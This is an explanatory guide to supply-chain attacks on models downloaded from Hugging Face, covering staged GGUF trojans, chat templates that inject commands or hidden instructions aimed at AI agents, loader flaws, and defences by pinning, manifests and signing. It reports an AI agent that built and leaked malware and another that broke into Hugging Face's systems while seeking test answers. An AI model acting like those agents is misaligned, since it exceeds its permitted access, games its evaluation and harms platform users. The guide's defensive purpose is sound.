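Malicious models can also steal credentials. On 24 November 2026 a new account published a supposed Llama model whose files contained a password stealer and no weights. The security company JFrog traced it to an AI agent that had published its own secrets by running the stealer on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) adds that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day and that JFrog found no sign of real victims. But a publisher who loads a model like this could lose a write token, which the thief could use to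 alter models that people already trust.

A team cannot see how well a publisher protects its tokens, but it can ask, and it can look for uploads that the publisher has not announced. If a token is stolen, the real owner can still confirm whether an upload is genuine, unlike after a sale. The team should also check that its own tokens grant only the permissions they need, such as read-only access for a server that only downloads models.

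### A publisher who adds the harm later

An attacker can also publish a model that looks harmless and change it after people start downloading it. An account called Mir2k did this in November 2026 with two models in the GGUF format, both "uncensored" versions modified to refuse fewer requests.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes how the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found GGUF files that contained malware. The malware, a Windows trojan, was hidden after the weights, in a part of each file that the software for running GGUF models never reads. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. Loading the model did not start the trojan, but the attacker later changed the chat template so that the model began every answer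 with a command that would unpack it if a user copied and ran the command.

The dates below come from Düzgün's report, ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) and the German site KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k, a new account, creates 14 repositories. Twelve are empty and have the names of models that people expected to come out, such as Qwen4-27B. |
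| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads the two models with the trojan inside and clean chat templates. |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates, then replaces them again with a version that searches more of the user's files for the model. Malspark runs its scan on the same day. |
| 27 | Malspark publishes its findings. The two models have 1,946 downloads between them. |
| 29 | Hugging Face has disabled both repositories by this date. |

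Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November received a version that never showed the command. ThreatRoundup notes that antivirus programs and scanners for pickle files did not flag the live files.

Mir2k was only days old, so it had not earned the trust that ShadyPanda built over years of publishing working extensions. The case is an example of staging, in which an attacker puts the harmful part in place first and switches it on later. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack combining a hidden program with a later template change. A more patient attacker could do the same after months of honest updates.

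Pinning would have given only partial protection. A team that approved one of the models on 25 November and pinned that version would have kept the clean template, but also a file containing a trojan. The first version of a model therefore needs as careful a check as any update.

The same scan found three malicious models from another account, timdedid. Their templates added hidden instructions aimed at AI agents that can run commands. Hugging Face had disabled these models too by 29 November, but KIberblick found one of the files still available that day on Ollama, another site for downloading models. KIberblick identified the copy by its hash, and it had 173 downloads there. When a hub removes a model, a team should also check for copies from other sources.

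### Compromise or sale of the hub

Teams that download from Hugging Face also depend on the company's own security. From 9 to 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agent ran on its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models were looking for the answers to the test.

An intruder got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, one involving remote code and the other a template. Model repositories can also contain remote code and templates, though in this attack the code ran on Hugging Face's machines and not on a user's. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials.

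After the intrusion, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. However, the intruding agent had gained permission to change source code and proposed a change to test the build system, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze of Hugging Face's later technical report. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to the code.

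Someone who could alter those packages might do more damage than someone who took over a single model. Teams use Hugging Face's libraries to download and load models, so a harmful version could ignore a pinned commit or run code that no model repository contains. Teams should pin the version of their loading library as well as the versions of their models. Hugging Face's findings come from its own investigation, and according to noze's summary, no independent forensic report had confirmed them at the time.

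The hub may also get a new owner. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, writes that Hugging Face's chief executive approached him about the sale, and promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and won't require users to have Nvidia hardware.

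Nvidia's purchase of the hub matters for a team's list because the hub's owner decides who can reuse a deleted name, how long redirects last and how the hub protects its systems. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, so it would both own the platform and publish on it. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to interfere with anyone's models, but teams should check whether the rules on names, transfers and access change after the sale, as they would with any other new owner.

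### The six routes for the support assistant

Pinning helps with the first five routes, though it can cause an outage when someone re-registers a name. If an attacker re-registers `ExampleLab` and uploads a new model, the company's request fails because the attacker's repository does not contain the pinned commit. The company loses access to the model but does not run the attacker's version. Keeping a private copy of the approved version on the company's own servers would avoid the outage too.

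| Route | What happens to the assistant | What the team could see | Defences that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or handover | The volunteer gives the adapter to a stranger, who uploads a harmful version | A redirect if the adapter moves, or only a new commit if the stranger gets the password | Pinning, watching for a new owner, reviewing each update |
| Deletion and re-registration | ExampleLab deletes its organisation and an attacker registers the name | 404 errors at first, then a working repository with a different history | Pinning, a private copy, watching for a missing owner |
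| Transfer and re-registration | BiggerLab moves the base model and deletes ExampleLab, and an attacker registers the old name | A 307 reply and a missing old owner, then no redirect | Switching to the new name after confirming the move, pinning, a private copy |
| Stolen token | A thief uploads a harmful adapter as the volunteer | A new commit that the volunteer did not make | Pinning, reviewing each update, asking the volunteer |
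| Harm added later | The volunteer publishes a clean adapter and replaces it once companies depend on it | A new commit from the same owner | Pinning, reviewing the first version and each update |
| Compromise or sale of the hub | An intruder alters the base model, the adapter or the loading library | Possibly nothing until the hub announces it; a sale would be public | A private copy, hashes stored outside the hub, a fixed version of the library |

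## Pinning a model to an exact version

Pinning a model to one commit takes a few minutes, but the pin covers only the repository it names. Models often load files from other repositories, which need their own pins, and finding them all takes longer.

### Finding the hash and using it

Developers can copy a commit's full hash from the repository's commit history on the hub, according to Hugging Face. A team that already uses the model should pin the commit it tested, which may no longer be the latest. Hugging Face's example paths show that the download library caches files in folders named after the commit they came from, so the machine that ran the tests still has the right hash in a folder name unless someone has emptied the cache.

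The hash should come from the history of `main`, not from a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner has not yet accepted. The library can also download from pull requests, and the hash of a stranger's pull request looks like any other.

With pins, the support assistant's loading code looks like this (the hashes are invented):

```python
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
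    "ExampleLab/Base-8B",
    revision="4b1d7c90e2a85f3367cd01be92f4a6d85e07c3b1",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
    "ExampleLab/Base-8B",
    revision="4b1d7c90e2a85f3367cd01be92f4a6d85e07c3b1",
)
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    base,
    "example-volunteer/support-adapter",
    revision="a07e52d19c6b4f8830de71f5c2984b6ad13f70ce",
)
```

Every download call needs its own `revision`. The tokenizer is in the same repository as the base model, but a separate call downloads it, and without a hash that call would fetch the latest version. The chat template usually comes with the tokenizer, so if a team pinned only the model, the repository's owner could still rewrite the team's prompts by changing the template.

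The team should store these lines with the rest of the application's code. The company's own version history then records who changed the model and when, and a colleague can review each change first.

### What an owner can still change

| What the code requests | What it receives | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | The latest files on `main` | The owner can replace any file |
| A branch, such as `main` | The latest files on that branch | The owner can replace any file |
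| A tag, such as `v1.0` | The commit that the tag points to that day | The owner can delete the tag and create it again on another commit |
| A pull request, such as `refs/pr/1` | The latest version of the proposal | Whoever opened the pull request can add to it |
| A full commit hash | That commit | The owner can make the commit unavailable but can't change its files |

Setting `revision="main"` doesn't pin a model to a version. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* lists `main` as the default, so the setting changes nothing. A tag protects better against accidents, because an honest owner rarely moves one, but a hostile owner can still move it.

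A version number in a repository's name is no safer, because the owner can still upload new files to that repository. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that many publishers create a new repository for each major or minor release, so a name like `Base-8B-v2` looks like a fixed version. The study counted only 3,471 changes that publishers had marked with a version label in the model's name, and found other significant changes with no such label.

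### Finding calls without a pin

Bandit is a free program that searches Python code for security problems. Its check for unpinned Hugging Face downloads, *B615*, flags calls that give no revision or that give a branch, tag or pull request. A developer runs `bandit -r` followed by the name of the code folder, and Bandit prints the file, line number and rating for each problem. B615 problems are rated medium severity and high confidence. The check first appeared in version 1.8.6 (2025).

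B615 is a good first step, but it won't find everything. The examples in its documentation cover models, tokenizers, datasets and single files, but not the `PeftModel` call that loads the support assistant's adapter. Bandit also reads only Python, so it misses model names in settings files and in the commands that start servers. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models and found model names scattered across code, settings files and documentation, often inconsistently. Of these projects, 52.6% used more than one model.

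Few public projects pin everything. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel, who wrote B615, searched the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. Their automatic scan rated 1,618 of these (97%) unsafe, 48 partly safe and only two safe. The 55% figure from Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is much lower, but it covers a different set of projects and also counts calls to commercial services. Neither figure measures how many running services lack pins, because public code includes examples and experiments that nobody relies on, and most companies keep their own code private.

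Some teams may have left models unpinned on purpose. Baseten's *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security*, advice from a model-hosting company, recommends always pinning software packages but says that models do not always need it. It recommends pinning models that come with remote code, and pinning for performance tests or where an application's security rules require it. This advice leaves out too much, because the chat-template backdoors described earlier needed no remote code, and neither does a harmful change to the weights.

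### What one pin leaves loose

| Dependency | How to find it | How to pin it |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's base model | Look for `base_model_name_or_path` in `adapter_config.json` | Load the base model in its own call, with its own hash |
| Remote code in a second repository | Look under `auto_map` in `config.json` for a repository name followed by two hyphens | Set `code_revision` to a commit in the second repository |
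| Kernels | Search the code and configuration for `get_kernel` and for names of the form owner/name | Use a commit hash or a lock file |
| Tokenizer | Search for `AutoTokenizer` and similar calls | Give the call its own hash |
| Datasets used at run time | Search for `load_dataset` | Give the call its own hash |

Loading an adapter can also load a base model that the team didn't request. Hugging Face explains that if a developer passes an adapter's name to `from_pretrained`, the library reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration and loads that model first. The configuration has a field for the base model's revision, but it is often empty. In that case, the adapter's owner has specified the base model only by name, and the base model's owner can change what loads under that name.

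Kernels are small programs that do one of a model's calculations quickly, usually on a graphics chip. The Transformers library can download them from the hub, and until March 2026 a flaw let whoever wrote a model's configuration file choose which ones. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how the library copied every entry in a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including an internal one called `_attn_implementation_internal`. If that entry had the form owner/name, the library treated it as a kernel repository, downloaded it and ran its Python code, even if the user had left `trust_remote_code` off.

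Pinning the model would have fixed the name of the kernel repository but not its contents. A team could have checked a model whose configuration named a harmless kernel, then pinned the model. If the kernel's owner had later uploaded new code, the team's servers would have run it the next time they downloaded the kernel.

Pluto Security reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2 on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, so the number of machines at risk was far below 232 million.

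Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, ignores that entry in downloaded configurations. It also refuses kernels from outside Hugging Face's `kernels-community` organisation unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. That option is on for the support assistant's base model, so the team has to check for outside kernels itself.

The flaw also shows the risk of pinning a library and then forgetting about it. NVD published its entry on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was one line in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. A team should pin its loading library to a version that includes known fixes and sign up for security alerts about it. Another flaw, in version 5.2.0, let a LightGlue model's configuration override a user's choice to leave `trust_remote_code` off, according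 to *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software.

Teams that load kernels themselves can pin them with a lock file. The command described in Hugging Face's *kernels lock* finds the current commit of each kernel that a project lists and writes the hashes to `kernels.lock`. The team should check those commits before relying on them, since the command records whatever is current that day. Hugging Face's *Lock kernel versions* describes one function that downloads a locked kernel if it is missing and another, `load_kernel`, that stops with an error instead. Newer releases of the `kernels` package require a version or a revision for every kernel, according to Hugging Face's *Migrate from older versions*. But a version is only a major number, such as 1, and the maintainer can publish new code under the same number. A revision can be a branch, a tag or a commit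 hash, according to Hugging Face's *Kernels API Reference*, and only a commit hash is an exact pin.

### When the software ignores the pin

A team can set every pin correctly and still load unpinned files. Operators of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, can pin a model with the `--revision` setting. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM did not apply that setting to everything it loaded, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026). Depending on the model, it could fetch remote code, GGUF files, image processors or extra weights from the default branch instead.

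Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* gives the example of Kimi-Audio, a speech model. vLLM loaded the main weights from the pinned commit but the part that processes sound from the latest version of the same repository. The repository's owner could have changed how the model processed users' speech while the operator's records still showed the approved commit.

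The cache can reveal this kind of problem. If a new server starts with an empty cache and one repository ends up with two snapshot folders, something has loaded files from a version other than the pinned one.

A team can also test for missing pins by loading the model offline. It downloads everything on its list to a clean machine, disconnects the machine from the network and starts the application. Anything missing from the list should then cause an error. According to Hugging Face, the `local_files_only` option in its download functions uses the cached file and avoids a download. Disconnecting the machine is a stricter test because it also blocks downloads by code that doesn't use Hugging Face's library.

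### The Diffusers flaw: checking one version and running another

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Like Transformers, it is supposed to run a repository's own Python code only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. The flaw CVE-2026-45804 let an attacker get around that check by changing the repository during a download. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) sets out the sequence:

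1. A user loads a model without specifying a revision. Diffusers requests the model's main settings file, and the hub sends the one from the latest commit, A.
2. Diffusers checks that file for any mention of custom code. It finds none, so it continues.
3. The attacker uploads a new commit, B, which contains a Python file and settings that refer to it.
4. Diffusers requests the rest of the files. This is a separate request for the latest version, so the hub sends commit B.
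5. Diffusers reads the settings again, this time from commit B, and runs the Python file without another check.

The attacker has very little time for step 3. The gap between the two requests is about half a second according to OSV's entry, and Zaban and Shani (2026), who found the flaw, measured about 0.3 seconds in *FaceHugger*. Nobody could time the switch for a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could switch repeatedly between a clean and a harmful version, and some of the many people downloading it would get the wrong combination. Only a first or forced download was at risk, since Diffusers skips the second request when it already has all the files.

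Using a full commit hash ensures that both requests fetch the same commit, whereas the owner can move a branch or tag to a different commit between the two requests.

Zaban and Shani also describe two related flaws that a pin does not stop. In CVE-2026-44827, the check and the loader looked for custom code in different ways. When the user hadn't named any, the loader turned the empty setting into the word "None" and looked for `None.py`, which the check never looked for. A repository could include a harmful `None.py` in a single commit, and anyone who pinned that commit would have run it every time. A team can easily search its pinned repositories for a file with that name.

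CVE-2026-44513 covers three cases in which the check missed custom code. If a user loaded a model from one repository and custom code from another, the check searched only the first. If the model was already on the user's disk, Diffusers skipped the check, whether the custom code came from the hub or from the local folder. Pinning the model's repository doesn't pin code in a second one, and a folder on disk has no revision to request. Keeping a private copy would not have helped either.

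Diffusers 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, fixed all three flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads custom code. Teams that use Diffusers need to run that version or later and also pin every repository to a full commit hash.

Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers that affects the support assistant more directly. Once a user turns on `trust_remote_code`, some of the library's functions fetch the configuration from one commit and the Python code from whichever commit is latest a moment later. The library warns that it has downloaded a new version of the code and advises pinning a revision, but it runs the code anyway. On a server that starts automatically, probably nobody would read the warning in time.

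### Code that downloads something else when it runs

A pin fixes the files in a repository but not what those files fetch from elsewhere. The fake privacy-filter repository described earlier fetched a malicious command this way, through a script that its page told users to run. HiddenLayer found that the script first produced fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums. The function fetched the command from a public text-sharing website and, on Windows machines, ran it in a hidden window. The command installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

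The attacker could change that command at any time without touching the repository. A user with a pinned copy could have run the script safely one day and had their passwords stolen the next, even though no file in the copy had changed. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account whose scripts fetched their command from the same address, so a single edit there would have changed what all seven did.

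HiddenLayer concluded that the repository's download count and 667 likes were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

The QuickLens extension hid its harmful code in the same way. Before pinning a repository with remote code, a reviewer should therefore look for lines that open network connections, decode hidden text or start other programs. The team should also block the model server from connecting to anything it doesn't need. Hugging Face's offline setting is not enough because it controls only the library's own downloads, and a malicious script can connect without the library.

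### When the pinned commit is missing

If someone deletes a repository or registers its old name, a new server that requests the pinned commit should fail to load the model. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download* shows that the download library has separate errors for a missing repository and a missing revision. A missing repository usually means the owner deleted it or made it private.

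A missing revision is more suspicious, because it can mean that an attacker has re-registered the name. But a developer may also have mistyped the hash, or the owner may have merged old commits to save space. The team should find out which happened before changing the pin.

An attacker with a full copy of the old repository could upload its old commits along with a new harmful one. The pinned request would then succeed, but it would return the files the team had approved, because a commit's hash depends on its contents.

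Loading code should never respond to either error by retrying without the hash, because the application would then download the latest version just when an attacker may have taken over the name. Programmers often add such a retry to keep a service running, and an engineer might do the same by hand during an outage. The only safe fallback is the same commit, loaded from a server's cache or the team's private copy.

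Ordinary maintenance can break pins too. Hugging Face said it had moved kernels to a new type of repository and would take down the old repositories from 13 September 2026. Any project still relying on an old repository would need to find the kernel's new location and check it before setting a new pin.

### The support assistant's complete list

The appliance company searches its code and finds three names without a hash: `ExampleLab/Base-8B`, `example-volunteer/support-adapter` and `example-volunteer/refund-phrases`. The last is a small dataset that the assistant uses at run time to word its answers. A colleague added it after the March tests, so the team has never checked it.

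For the two models, the team finds the March commits in the cache of the machine that ran the tests. The adapter's commit is older than the one on `main`, which now holds the stranger's upload, so copying the latest hash from the hub would have pinned that upload. Nobody tested the dataset in March, so the team reads it through and pins the commit it read.

The team then looks inside each repository. The adapter's configuration lists `ExampleLab/Base-8B` as its base model without a revision, so the team loads the base model in a separate pinned call, as in the code above. The tokenizer call had no hash either.

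The offline test reveals one more dependency. ExampleLab's remote code fails because it can't download a kernel called `ExampleLab/fast-layer`, which it requests as version 1. The colleague who read that file in March was looking for harmful code and saw nothing wrong with the line that requests the kernel. The team asks ExampleLab to request it by commit hash instead. ExampleLab does so in a new commit, which the team reviews and tests before moving its pin.

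| Dependency | Where the team found it | What it pins |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with its configuration and remote code | The application's code | The new ExampleLab commit, after review and testing |
| Tokenizer and chat template | A separate call in the application's code | The same ExampleLab commit |
| Adapter | The application's code | The commit tested in March |
| The adapter's base model | `adapter_config.json` | Nothing extra, since the base model has its own pinned call |
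| Dataset of refund phrases | The application's code | The commit the team has read |
| Kernel | The offline test | A commit hash in ExampleLab's remote code |
| Transformers, PEFT (the adapter library), `kernels` and the download library | The list of installed packages | Exact versions that include the known fixes |

The team repeats the offline test with the new pins, and this time the assistant starts. The team then adds Bandit to the checks that run whenever someone changes the code, so that a new call without a hash is more likely to be noticed.

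## Checking files with hashes and signatures, and keeping a private copy

A pinned commit hash specifies which version the hub should send, but the team still has to check that the files it receives are the ones it approved. This is especially important for the weights, which Hugging Face stores outside Git.

### What a commit hash covers

Git stores small files such as the configuration and the chat template directly, and the commit hash depends on their contents. Weights are too large for that. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, the repository holds a small pointer file in place of each large file, and the data sits in remote storage. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* lists the real file's SHA-256 hash and size in bytes among the pointer's contents. The commit hash therefore covers the weights indirectly. If the owner changes one number in the weights, their SHA-256 hash changes,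 which changes the pointer and therefore the commit hash.

Commit hashes on Hugging Face have 40 characters, the length of a SHA-1 hash. SHA-1 is older than SHA-256, and in 2017 researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker would have to prepare both files in advance, and Git checks for signs of the known attack, so a forged commit is unlikely. But Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* shows that the hub also identifies small files by SHA-1 and uses SHA-256 only for large ones. A team that records its own SHA-256 hash for every file doesn't have to rely on SHA-1.

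The remote storage system, Xet, has replaced an older one called Git LFS. It became the default for new users in May 2025, and Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that 500,000 repositories had moved by July. Xet splits each file into chunks of about 64 KB and stores identical chunks only once. To download a file, a program requests the list of its chunks, fetches the chunks and joins them.

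Xet also has its own file hash. *XET*, a draft specification of the system (Denis, 2026), describes how a program builds this hash from the chunks' hashes, using a method called BLAKE3. The pointer contains both the Xet hash and the SHA-256. Both are 64 characters long, so anyone who copies a hash from the hub should check which one it is, because the Xet hash won't match the output of an ordinary SHA-256 program.

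### Why the hub's own value is not enough

The SHA-256 value that the hub displays for a large file comes from the pointer. When an owner uploads new weights, the hub displays a new value that matches them, so comparing a download's hash with that value will catch a damaged file but not a hostile update.

Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command has a similar limit. It recomputes the hashes of the files on the team's disk and compares them with the hub's values. A team can give it a full commit hash, so it is a good way to find files that have changed since the download. But Hugging Face supplies both the files and the hashes, so an intruder who controlled the hub's replies could change both.

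Each large file in the cache folder has a SHA-256 hash as its name, but the download library takes that name from the hub, so it doesn't prove that anyone recomputed the hash from the downloaded data. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires programs to check the length of each piece they fetch from Xet, which catches a download that stopped early but not altered data of the same length.

The team therefore needs hashes that it computed itself when it approved the model. It should keep them somewhere that neither the hub nor the model's owner can change.

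### Making and using a manifest

A manifest is a list of every file in an approved version, with its size and hash. A team can make one with a short script:

1. Download the pinned commit into an empty folder, and test and review that copy.
2. List every file in the folder and its subfolders, including documentation and hidden files. Delete any record-keeping files that the download program left behind.
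3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file from the bytes on disk, and record it with the file's path and exact size.
4. Add the repository's name, the commit hash, the date and the name of the person who approved it.
5. Save the manifest with the application's code, under a version number. A new approved version of the model gets a new manifest, and the old one stays in the history.
6. Before each load, recompute everything and refuse to start if a file has changed, is missing or is not on the list.

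The last step has to cover unlisted files because a loading library's behavior depends partly on which files are present. In one of the Diffusers flaws described earlier, an extra file called `None.py` was enough to run an attacker's code, and a check of only the listed files would have missed it.

The program that serves the model should load it from the folder the script just checked, and should not have write permission there. Otherwise someone could swap a file between the check and the load.

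Suppose an engineer at the appliance company sets up a server by hand and copies the volunteer's adapter from the hub without the pin. The script compares the folder with the March manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened to their first eight characters.

| File | Size in bytes | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `README.md` | 2,304 | 71bb09fe | 71bb09fe | Match |
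| `adapter_config.json` | 812 | 9e41c07b | 9e41c07b | Match |
| `adapter_model.safetensors` | 33,588,528 | 5ad2f816 | c3708e4d | Changed |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 1,950 | None | 0f6a92d3 | Not on the list |

The server refuses to start. The stranger changed the values of the weights but not their number, so the file is the same size as before, and a check on size alone would have missed the change. A real manifest should contain all 64 characters of each hash, because an attacker could find a file that matches the first eight after about four billion tries, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

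Hashing a model takes about as long as reading its files from disk, provided the processor can keep up, which may require hashing several files at once. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which takes 70 seconds to read at 2 GB per second, or 4 minutes and 40 seconds at 500 MB per second. If the server has enough memory, the operating system keeps the files there after the check, so the model then loads faster.

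In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) hashed the 263 GB repository of Llama-3.1-70B in 167 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The 2.3 TB repository of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes. Smaller models took only a second or two because their files were already in memory. To save time, the researchers split large files into 1 GB pieces, hashed the pieces in parallel and then hashed the list of results. The final value differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256, so a team that uses this method has to record it in its manifest.

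### How signing works

A manifest records what the team downloaded, which may not be what the publisher released. If a thief replaced the weights before the team's first download, the manifest would contain the hashes of the thief's files. A signature can connect the files to the publisher.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a free program for signing models. Google (2025) announced its first stable version in April 2025, in partnership with Nvidia and HiddenLayer. The program creates a small separate file containing a manifest of the model's files and a signature over the whole manifest, so if the weights, configuration or tokenizer are changed after signing, verification fails for the whole model.

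Publishers can sign with a long-term key, but then they have to protect it for years. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids this by using a new key each time. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, signing goes as follows:

1. The publisher logs in to an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which confirms who they are, for example by their email address.
2. The publisher's computer creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking.
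3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity. It is valid for about ten minutes.
4. The computer hashes the model's files and signs the result.
5. It sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log, which returns proof that it has added the entry.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof alongside the model. Nobody needs the private key again.

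Rekor is a transparency log, so anyone can read it, and its operator can add entries but can't quietly change or remove old ones. The log contains no model weights. Rekor combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, it only has to supply the hashes needed to recompute that final one, about 20 for a log of a million entries.

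To check a model, a user runs the program's `verify` command with the model's folder, the signature file, the identity they expect and the identity provider. The program recomputes the hashes, checks the signature against the certificate, checks that the certificate names the expected identity and confirms the log entry. This works offline and adds about six milliseconds to the hashing time. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, it also works after the certificate has expired.

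The user should get the expected identity from somewhere other than the model's page, such as the publisher's own website, because an attacker who controls the page could put a different identity there. The program also has an option, listed in Sigstore's *Releases*, to ignore files in the folder that aren't in the signed manifest. Teams should leave this option off for the same reason their own script should refuse unlisted files.

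### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular key or identity signed these exact files. Sigstore's log also records roughly when they signed. The signature doesn't prove that the files are harmless, that they are the latest version, or that the signer is still the person the team decided to trust.

| Who publishes the harmful version | Can they sign it as the original publisher? |
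|---|---|
| A buyer who receives the hub account and the signing key or email account | Yes |
| A buyer who receives only the hub account | No |
| A stranger who re-registers a deleted name | No |
| A thief with a stolen upload token | No, unless the same system also signs the models |
| An intruder at the hub who alters stored files | No |

If the volunteer in the earlier example had signed the adapter and then handed over every password, the stranger's version would pass the check. Signing does much more against a stranger who registers `ExampleLab` after the real one has gone. The stranger controls the name on the hub but not ExampleLab's email accounts, so the program would reject the new model. This only works if the team insists on a signature from the identity it recorded. A team that accepts unsigned models, or any valid signature, gets no protection. (A change of signer is also a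 warning sign in its own right.)

This protection works only if nobody else can obtain the old identity. If ExampleLab let its internet domain expire, someone could buy the domain and receive its email. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could act as identity providers, which would make signing almost effortless. But if the identity were just the account name, a stranger who re-registered that name could sign as the old owner. To prevent this, the hub would need to give each account a permanent identifier that it never reuses.

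A publisher can discover a theft by watching the log for entries under its identity that it didn't make, as the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* advises. A thief can still sign a harmful model, but doing so leaves a public record.

### How many models have signatures

Few publishers sign their models, although there seems to be no recent count. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older tool that requires them to manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits for fewer than 2% of the hub's models. The Python Package Index, the main public site for Python software, dropped support for similar signatures in 2023 because few publishers used them and users couldn't verify many of those that existed.

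Nvidia signs each version of the models in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. A team that can get the same model from NGC or an unsigned repository should prefer the signed copy.

Signatures protect users only if someone verifies them, and users rarely check. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied how open-source projects use 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. In the recurring patterns the study found in the projects' Python code, no project verified where a model came from. Developers who use flagged models may be less careful than others, and some may run checks outside the code the study examined.

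Signing also offers less protection when a volunteer has converted the model. Many people run GGUF files containing quantized weights, which store each number with fewer bits to save space. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a lab's signature on the original weights doesn't cover the converted file. The volunteer can sign that file, but the new signature doesn't show that the conversion is faithful.

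The best proof that a GGUF file came from a particular original would be to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories, and none recorded everything needed to do so. They then tried four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, but could not reproduce any of the common four-bit files from the published information alone. After working out two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files they tested on ordinary PC processors. Honest publishers could therefore make their conversions checkable by recording a little more. Until they do, a team that needs GGUF can do its own conversion from the signed original and make a manifest of the result.

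### The case for signing everything

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers are already exploiting weaknesses in how people share models, and that hubs should make signatures a normal part of uploading. A hub could sign by default, verify each signature and display the result. Their evidence includes 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that a researcher found in 2023. Meiklejohn and colleagues also wrote the signing program they recommend.

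The researchers argue that signing is not premature, even though the tools for building models change quickly, because hubs can adopt it without changing those tools. To critics who might object to the extra computation, they reply that signing added only about half a second to hashing time in their tests.

The time spent hashing is the more serious drawback. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify very large models at every stage of their life, especially since each round of further training creates a new model that needs a new signature. It proposes moving the work to graphics chips. That may matter to a company that produces new versions of a terabyte-sized model every day, but a minute or two of hashing is a minor delay for a team that loads a few models when its servers start.

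A better objection is that signing doesn't address the most worrying case, a sale in which the buyer gets everything. The researchers accept that a signature doesn't show what a model does or how its publisher made it. Signing is still worth having because it deals with attacks that use stolen tokens or re-registered names, which need no cooperation from the original owner. But signing depends on the publisher, while a team can start keeping its own manifests today.

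### Keeping a private copy

A manifest can show that a file is wrong but can't supply the right one, so a team also needs to keep a private copy on its own servers and have all its deployments load from it. If the owner deletes the repository, a stranger replaces it or the hub goes down, the team can still start its servers with the files it tested. A private copy doesn't help if those files were harmful to begin with.

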